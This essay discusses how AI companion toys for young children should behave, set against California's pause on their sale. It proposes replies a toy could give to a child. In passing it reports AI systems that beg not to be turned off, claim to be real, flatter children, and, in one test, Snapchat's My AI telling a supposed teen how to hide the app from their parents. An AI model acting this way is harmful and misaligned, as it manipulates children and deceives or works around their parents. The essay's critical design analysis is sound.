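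The benefits of AI toys are mostly hypothetical so far, at least for preschoolers. A three-year-old would lose little from a pause until 2031, because she would still have ordinary stuffed animals and people to talk to. A pause protects a 12-year-old less, because she can use a chatbot on a phone instead, so the conditions in SB 1119 matter more at that age.

How well a standard protects children depends partly on who writes it. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to word state safety rules so that some of their key products are exempt. A strict standard can also amount to a ban. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared it might unintentionally stop minors from using such tools altogether,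 since no company can guarantee that a language model will never say certain things.

SB 867 sets no test for toys to pass, so a company can't earn an early exemption by showing that its toy is safe. The law also assigns nobody to study the toys or write standards during the pause on sales. If no one else does, the toys can go back on sale in January 2031 under whatever rules then apply to chatbots in general.

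## Character traits, limits and refusals for a child's AI companion

California's ban on AI toys doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding how such a toy should behave. Developers have to decide, because every persona needs instructions. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) includes the instructions for a character named Hanna, "an AI companion to a child". They tell the model to "always be a loving, safe, and fun companion", to stay positive, to avoid upsetting topics and to keep each reply to two sentences. Most of these instructions are open to dispute, though each sounds sensible.

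Between them, researchers, advocates and companies have proposed versions of the following:

| Traits | Limits | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Warm without claiming to love or need the child | Stops at once, however the child words it | Promising to keep secrets from caregivers |
| Brief, so that the child does most of the inventing | Doesn't coax the child to stay | Posing as a person |
| Willing to disagree | Remembers only what parent and child can see and delete | Taking an adult's place when the child is distressed |
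| Steady in character | Has a planned ending | Selling |

Nobody has tested the whole list on children, and some of the items conflict.

Nomisha Kurian's framework for child-safe AI is broader. The University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’* reports that Kurian examined real cases in which AI systems responded badly to children, or to adults posing as children. Kurian uses "empathy gap" to describe the underlying problem that a language model can produce caring sentences without understanding the child's situation. The framework covers eight areas, from how well the software understands children's speech to regulation and the involvement of families. It consists mostly of questions, such as whether the system directs a distressed child to people who can help. These questions apply to homework chatbots as well as companions, and to every age up to 18, so they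 don't settle what a toy bear should say during pretend play.

### Warm, but not needy

In Brookings' *Raising Young Children in an AI World* (2026), the psychologist Kathy Hirsh-Pasek complains that AI tells children it loves them, that it missed them while they were away and that they shouldn't turn it off. The last two seem worse than the first. A girl can enjoy hearing that a toy loves her and still run off to play, but she may feel unkind leaving a toy that says it misses her.

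*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) recommends "secure, non-needy attachment" and proposes that companions avoid expressing fear, suffering or vulnerability by default. It cites an experiment in which participants left a Nao robot on more often when it fearfully objected to being switched off than when it didn't object. Many gave compassion as a reason. Most of the paper's other proposals are, by its own account, untested hypotheses.

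They allow an exception for an AI pet designed to be looked after, if the benefit clearly outweighs the harm. This matters for young children, who like looking after their toys. The three-year-old who carried a baby ghost around in a box seems to have benefited from its needs, but she decided what they were, and they ended when she lost interest. An AI toy could accept care in the same way, by drinking the medicine when a child plays doctor, without ever saying it is ill.

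A persona that follows this advice is hard to write. A model told to be "loving", as Hanna is, will probably reply "I love you too" eventually. One with a strict filter on the subject may produce something like Gabbo's warning about guidelines. It would be safer to describe the toy's manner (attentive, cheerful, interested in the child's ideas) and separately rule out claims about its own feelings.

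### Leaving most of the game to the child

Hanna's two-sentence limit keeps the toy from lecturing, but the toy can still take over a game in two sentences. "Oh no, a dragon has stolen the cake! Let's chase it to the castle" decides the villain, the crime and the destination. A better limit would let the toy invent at most one thing at a time, and only when the child has left a gap.

A toy that ends every reply with a question also steers the game, because the child spends her time answering. The toy should sometimes just say "Ooh!" or nothing at all, and it should wait longer than Gabbo did for a child to finish.

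The main objection to short replies is that some children want ideas, like a boy who says "I don't know what happens next" three times. Short replies may also make these toys less helpful for learning language, since a child who hears only "Ooh!" won't pick up many words, though she will do more of the talking herself. Nobody has compared short replies with long ones, but researchers could easily give the same toy long replies in half of the homes and short ones in the rest, then count how much the children say.

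### Willing to disagree

Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* objects that AI toys keep children engaged by being "ever-compliant", unlike three- and four-year-olds at nursery. Hirsh-Pasek made a similar point in the Brookings discussion when she said that "AI will praise your child 14 more times than you will", though she didn't say where the number came from.

Knox and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from unconditional amiability. Sycophancy is flattering or agreeing with someone at the expense of the truth or that person's interests. Unconditional amiability is liking someone whatever they do, and a companion can have it while still correcting mistakes. They think both may be harmful, the second because it could make people less tolerant of friction with one another. The case against sycophancy is much stronger. A sycophantic toy might confirm a child's mistake about which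 day the caterpillar in a picture book ate its pears, but it might also agree that the roof is a good place to jump from, which is dangerous. It is less clear that a four-year-old would be better off with a toy that sometimes disliked her.

A toy that disagrees with children also needs a source for its opinions. Spichak reports that a toy called Miiloo, which runs on the Chinese model DeepSeek, reprimands children who ask why President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh and calls the remark "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful". A developer could avoid the worst such responses by limiting the toy's disagreement to facts, safety and the treatment of other people.

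Disagreement about the game itself is harder to judge. A designer could make a toy insist on being the dragon, so that the child would have to bargain as she would with a friend. But a friend actually wants to be the dragon, while the toy's preference would be a device to make her practise bargaining. She might reasonably feel that a toy should just do as it is told.

### Steady in character

Like Winnicott, Knox and colleagues prefer constancy, but their cases involve adults, such as the ChatGPT users who mourned when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its main interface. They recommend that companies preserve a companion's shared history with its user when upgrading it. Safety fixes will still require some changes, and a company can't promise that a new language model will sound exactly like the old one.

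A companion should keep the same character from day to day but still be able to play other roles in a game. A bear who is Bruno on Monday should still be Bruno on Tuesday, but he should also agree to play a burglar for ten minutes. Planned change may not undermine this consistency. Dezeen mentions Sweekar, an AI pet whose speech is meant to progress from baby-like sounds to fluent conversation. A child who expects her pet to grow up probably won't feel that someone has replaced it.

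Children could also choose the character themselves. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which children cared whether a talking stuffed animal's voice fitted the character they had imagined for it. They also cite evidence that young children value objects they made themselves more highly than equivalent ones made by others. Letting a child choose the toy's name and voice, and not changing them afterwards, would give her back some say in who the character is. It would probably also make her fonder of the toy, which is a drawback if the company might close in a year.

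### Stopping, and letting the child leave

The Seattle children had to find the one phrase that would switch their toys off. A language model can easily recognise "go to bed", "be quiet" and "that's enough" as the same request. The toy should stop even when "Stop!" may be part of a game about catching thieves. If it stops by mistake, the child loses a few seconds, whereas a toy that wrongly carries on teaches her that it doesn't listen. A button she has to hold while talking would avoid the problem, since she could end the conversation by letting go.

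Curio's *The Truth About AI Toys and Emotional Attachment* lists its own signs of healthy use, including that "turning it off or walking away isn't a fight". Elias's argument with Grok, a Curio toy rocket, was a fight, but a badly chosen command caused it, not his attachment to the toy.

Curio also accepts that a toy that makes a child feel bad about leaving is nudging her towards attachment, and that toy makers, itself included, must "actively design against" this. Few people publicly defend coaxing, but even well-meant wording can coax a child to stay. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion might say "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." The first sentence is fine, but the second reminds the child that someone is waiting and makes a promise that depends on the company's finances. The companion could just say "Bye! Have fun!" instead.

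Some children will want the toy to start conversations with them. According to *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Ivy wanted Gabbo to have a phone number "So it can talk to us whenever they want." Such requests are a weak reason for a company to send notifications, because a child may not have thought about the toy calling at bedtime, and she can already start a conversation whenever she likes.

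### What it remembers, and how it ends

Curio says parents can have transcripts deleted before the usual 90 days are up. A stricter design would keep only a short list of facts, such as the dog's name and where yesterday's story stopped. The parent could read the list on a phone. The child could ask "What do you know about me?", hear the same list, and tell the toy to forget something.

One drawback is that, without full transcripts, parents would find it harder to check what the toy has been saying. Knox and colleagues raise another concern, that people who can edit a companion's memory may delete a quarrel instead of learning to make up. There is nobody to make up with when the companion is a toy, so the concern is about the habits the user forms. It applies more to a teenager than to a child who wants her bear to forget that she wet the bed.

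Even an accurate memory can cause trouble if a toy repeats what it remembers in front of other people. One comic that children completed in the Seattle study featured a toy that hears about a friend's mean comment and later mentions it while the children are playing together. A toy that can't tell who is in the room shouldn't volunteer anything a child has said about other people.

Companions also need a planned ending. Brookings warns that a "friend" could vanish overnight if the company shuts down. Knox and colleagues add that a companion might otherwise never end, and that some users feel guilty about leaving one. They want companies to publish a plan at launch, which could include insurance to keep the servers running, a commitment to release the code, or another organisation ready to take over.

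They also suggest giving the character a happy reason to leave. Tamagotchis that died of neglect distressed the children who looked after them, but some later ones grew up, found a partner and moved away. Such an ending may be kinder, but it is untrue if the character is really leaving because an investor pulled out, and the company still chooses the date. If the character is a soft toy rather than a chatbot, the maker could put the electronics in a pouch that a parent can remove. The bear would lose its voice, but the child would keep the bear and could speak for it herself. Nobody has tested whether children would accept a silent bear or find it upsetting.

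### Selling and posing as a person

A companion's refusal to sell has to cover other toys as well as subscriptions. The Curio toys in Seattle often mentioned one another as friends, and after Grok talked about celebrating its birthday with other toys, Joon asked when their birthdays were. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* treats this as interest in the toy's social world. But the friends are also products in the same range, so mentioning them can work as advertising and a child might ask for one for Christmas, though Curio may not have intended this. A character's friends could instead be things nobody sells, such as a snail and a cloud.

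Few people defend a toy that claims to be human, but claims that only imply it, such as having had pancakes for breakfast, are harder to judge. Children who met the red panda Fluffo credited it with many human abilities, so a toy that never says "I'm a person" could still leave a child with much the same impression. They did rate Fluffo below their parents, which makes Common Sense Media's statement that young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people" a little too sweeping.

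### Six moments

The better replies below are examples for a child of about four. They have not been tested, and families might find that some of them don't work.

| What the child says or does | Poor reply | Better reply (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| "I love you" | "I love you too! I missed you so much!" | "What a kind thing to say! Toys don't have feelings like yours, but I'm good at hugs." |
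| "I'm sad" | "Cheer up! Let's play a game!" | "Oh, you're sad. Which grown-up could give you a cuddle?" |
| Holds out an invisible present | "I can't open presents," or "Wow, a kite!" | "For me? What's inside?" |
| "Don't tell Mum" | "I promise. It's our secret." | "I can't promise to keep secrets. If something's worrying you, tell a grown-up you trust." |
| "Are you alive?" | "Of course! I'm your friend!" | "No, I'm a toy with a computer inside. I can be alive in our game, though." |
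| Hits the toy and calls it stupid | "Ouch! That hurts my feelings!" | "You sound cross. Shall I be quiet?" |

In its reply to "I love you", the companion accepts the affection without returning it, much as Jenny Gibson suggested after filming children with Gabbo. But a child who says "I love you" ten times a day shouldn't hear the disclaimer every time, and a girl who says it to her "baby" in a game of families may not need the disclaimer at all.

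The reply to "I'm sad" starts by repeating the feeling, so the child can correct the toy if it misheard. It then asks which grown-up the child could talk to, since the parent in the next room may be why the child is crying. Hanna's instructions to be positive and avoid upsetting topics could easily lead to the poor reply instead.

The University of Cambridge researchers recommend limiting how far toys encourage children to confide in them, and keeping the toys in shared family rooms, where an adult is more likely to notice a sad child. But Kurian cites a study in which children disclosed more about their mental health to a small robot than to a human interviewer, apparently because they didn't expect the robot to get them into trouble. A companion that refused all talk of feelings might take away a child's only way to start talking about them. As a compromise, the companion could say a few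 kind words and suggest finding an adult, but this will fail a child who has no adult to go to.

When a child offers the toy an invisible present, the toy can respond badly by refusing the game or by taking it over. It can instead ask what's inside, and if the child says "A snake!", it should act thrilled or terrified rather than ask another question.

### "Don't tell Mum"

If an AI toy promises to keep a child's secret, the promise is usually false, because the company stores what the child says and a parent may be able to read it. The promise also teaches a bad lesson, since adults who harm children often tell them to keep the harm secret. Kurian describes a test in which an adult posing as a teenager told Snapchat's My AI that their parents wanted to delete the app. The chatbot recommended talking honestly with the parents, then explained how to move the app to a device they wouldn't know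 about.

Most of a four-year-old's secrets are about biscuits or birthday presents, and a toy shouldn't respond to news of a surprise party with a child-protection message. The toy should never promise secrecy, but it also shouldn't repeat a confidence in front of the family, which upset the children who completed the comic about secrets. It should report to an adult only when the child may be in danger, and should tell the child this beforehand in words she can follow.

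The worst case is a child who says that a parent is hurting her. If the toy replies "Tell a grown-up you trust," she can choose a teacher or a grandmother, but that hardly helps if the toy has already sent the transcript to that parent's phone. The company would need trained people who could bypass the parent, as SB 1119 allows for suicide alerts, and a start-up selling plush toys may not be able to afford them.

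Older children have a stronger claim to privacy. A 14-year-old who tells a companion that he fancies someone in his class has a right to expect that his mother won't hear about it. He is also old enough to read a short list of what the company would pass on and to whom.

### When playing along misleads

Kurian asks whether an AI system keeps making clear that it isn't human and avoids suggesting that it has emotions. This is a good standard for a homework helper. But a toy that followed it literally during pretend play couldn't pretend to drink tea, sleep or be frightened of a dragon, which would spoil the kind of play that people most want to protect. However, if a toy may say anything in character, a company can defend every false claim, including Bondu's "I'm real as your friend," as part of the fun.

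The parents interviewed by Oh and colleagues would accept AI as a character or a temporary play partner, but not as an ongoing companion. The researchers point out that this limit may be hard to maintain, because a child's relationship with an AI may go further than its designers intended. The limit still suggests that it is useful to ask whether a particular sentence in the conversation makes a difference once the game is over.

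A toy can express feelings as part of a story, but they shouldn't give the child a reason to treat it differently outside the story. "I'm scared of the dragon" stops mattering when the dragon is dead, while "I'm scared when you turn me off" still matters at bedtime. Similarly, a toy can be hungry at a picnic that the child has laid out, but shouldn't tell her it is hungry while she is putting on her coat for nursery.

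It also matters who started the pretence. A child who says "Pretend you're my baby" knows she is pretending. When a toy introduces itself with a birthday and a favourite colour, the company has started the pretence, and the child may take these details as facts. The Seattle toys mixed such inventions with true statements about what they couldn't do. An invented favourite colour probably does no harm, since children also learn such things about puppets, but an invented sorrow might.

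*Toys that listen, talk, and play* describes an exchange in which Ivy asked the toy Grem whether it liked swimming in the dump. Grem answered that it couldn't swim, but that if it could, it would love to swim at a beautiful beach. The "if" kept the answer playful without making a false claim, but the answer also replaced the dump in Ivy's joke with somewhere nicer. Ivy was surprised that Grem couldn't swim, so she may have been joking less than it seemed.

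A toy often can't tell whether a child is pretending. A child who asks "Are you alive?" may be asking seriously, or may be playing a knight who is checking on a fallen comrade. A toy with only a microphone can't detect that the child is holding a plastic sword, or whether the tea she is about to pour is imaginary. When it is unsure, it can give both answers: "In our game, yes. Really, I'm a toy."

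This interrupts the game, but that may do less damage than a false belief. Some of the four-year-olds in Marjorie Taylor's study pointed out that their imaginary friend was pretend and kept playing. Hearing this from the bear might disappoint a child more, however, because the child wouldn't have chosen to interrupt the game.

The balance changes with age. A three-year-old is good at pretending, but "I'm a toy" is about as much of an explanation as she can take in, so what the toy avoids saying matters more than what it discloses. It can play along with almost anything she invents, but it shouldn't make its own claims about love, loneliness or pain. Her parents need the fuller explanation. According to Spichak, Emily Goodacre suggests labels, like those on food, that list the language model, the training data and the guardrails. A label would help parents choose a toy, though few would know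 how to interpret a model's name.

An eight-year-old can usually pretend with a toy while knowing what it really is. The eight- and nine-year-olds who heard that the robot Nao had no feelings mostly believed it and still liked the robot. A toy for this age can explain that it is a computer program that puts words together, then go back to playing a pirate. It still needs to give that explanation, because most of the nine-year-olds who met the robot Robovie thought Robovie had feelings.

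A fourteen-year-old usually knows when a character is an AI. A teenager who spends the evening talking to a vampire has chosen the fiction, and a reminder every few minutes that it's an AI would be annoying. But he may not know why the vampire always acts fascinated by him. Parents and experts who took part in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) wanted platforms to disclose the intentions and values behind each character. One said that young people themselves need to know "how this character is being designed to lead the conversation".

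They also proposed a neutral "lobby" character, which would check in with the young person after a conversation and prompt some reflection. This could ease the conflict between honesty and pretence, since the vampire could stay in character while the lobby character dealt with reality. Teenagers might well skip the lobby. It would suit an app better than a soft toy, because a bear that switched to a second, more serious voice could frighten a small child.

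### Civility without revenge

Knox and colleagues worry that companions that put up with abuse will make harsh talk feel normal. They propose consequences, such as a timeout after a hostile exchange, or a companion that becomes noticeably less engaged until the user tries to repair the relationship. This conflicts with Winnicott's theory that a toy should survive a child's attack without retaliating, since going cold until the child apologises is a form of retaliation.

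Timeouts also have practical problems. If a toy ignores "stop" but goes silent when a child calls it stupid, she will learn to call it stupid. She could also misread the silence. Kurian cites Sherry Turkle's observation that children took robots' failures to respond as a sign of dislike, which a rag doll can't show. If a toy used silence as a punishment, a child could mistake a flat battery for punishment after a bad afternoon. Hitting the toy may not even quieten it, since Curio says shaking is one way to make its toys start listening.

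The argument for teaching a child to be civil to a toy bear is about how she treats people. Nobody has shown that the bear minds rudeness, so it doesn't need to say that it does. When she is angry, it can say, "You sound cross. Shall I be quiet?" This responds to her anger and lets her end the exchange, and the bear stays as friendly as before. For a three-year-old, that is probably enough. She may also be hitting the bear because it is the villain in her game, in which case it should play along by groaning and falling over.

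If a ten-year-old insults the toy to show off to friends, endless good humour may only encourage him. The toy could decline to join in by saying, "I'm not playing that one. Pick something else, or tell me to stop." This sets a limit without the toy acting hurt, sulking or demanding an apology. If he starts insulting another child instead, the toy should disagree with him, because a real person can be hurt. Whether any of this affects how children speak to each other is unknown, and an adult who overhears is still better placed to deal with the insults.

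### The case for saying nothing

Brookings argued in November 2026 that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and that AI toys often break this rule. Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2025) also use the phrase in the title of their guest essay in *The Perfect Toy?*. On this view, a toy should ideally be silent. Linn and Franz (2026), of the advocacy group Fairplay, write that children lose the benefits of imaginative play "when algorithms decide what toys can say".

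The rule is hard for any conversational toy to meet, because the two sides of an ordinary conversation take turns and the toy supplies about half of the lines. It can get close to 10% only by often staying quiet or handing decisions back to the child, which is a stricter version of the brevity that Hanna's developers asked for.

In the Institute for Family Studies' *AI Chatbots for Kids*, Emily Harrison also wants to leave role play and imaginary friends to the child's imagination. She remembers playing mother to her favourite doll, and says her play was limited by her creativity and by what she knew, which was largely how her mother looked after her baby sister. Much of the game was working out from memory what a mother does, and a doll that asked for its bottle would have left her less to work out, though it could also have added things she had never seen.

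Those who see benefits mostly have particular children or skills in mind. Curio, which sells the toys, cites Fei Xu, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, for the view that back-and-forth exchange supports early language and social development. The company acknowledges that what this means when a toy provides the exchange is an open question. Dana Suskind told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier to read to a social robot, though they still have to learn to read in front of people. Even Hirsh-Pasek sees "real potential" in educational AI for the youngest children, probably for those who are neurodiverse, according to the Brookings transcript.

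These are reasons to build a reading partner or a tool for practising speech, but not a best friend. A reading partner can do its job without remembering secrets or saying it loves anyone.

Isolated children are the hardest case for people who think toys should stay silent, because a silent bear doesn't bring a lonely child any company either. But Knox and colleagues point out that a companion that works well with only one person competes with other people for the child's time. According to Dezeen, Gibson thinks designers should ask how a child would use the toy with a parent or sibling. A toy for a lonely child could suggest games that need two people and talk less once someone joins in. That won't help much if there is no second person. Kurian would then ask how to find one, which is a question more for a school or social worker than for a toy company.

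A talking toy could also stay silent unless the child asks it to speak. While it is silent, the child could play with it like an ordinary teddy bear and speak for both of them. Parents who want only that can buy a bear without a microphone for much less money, so the company would have to show what the voice adds for most three-year-olds.
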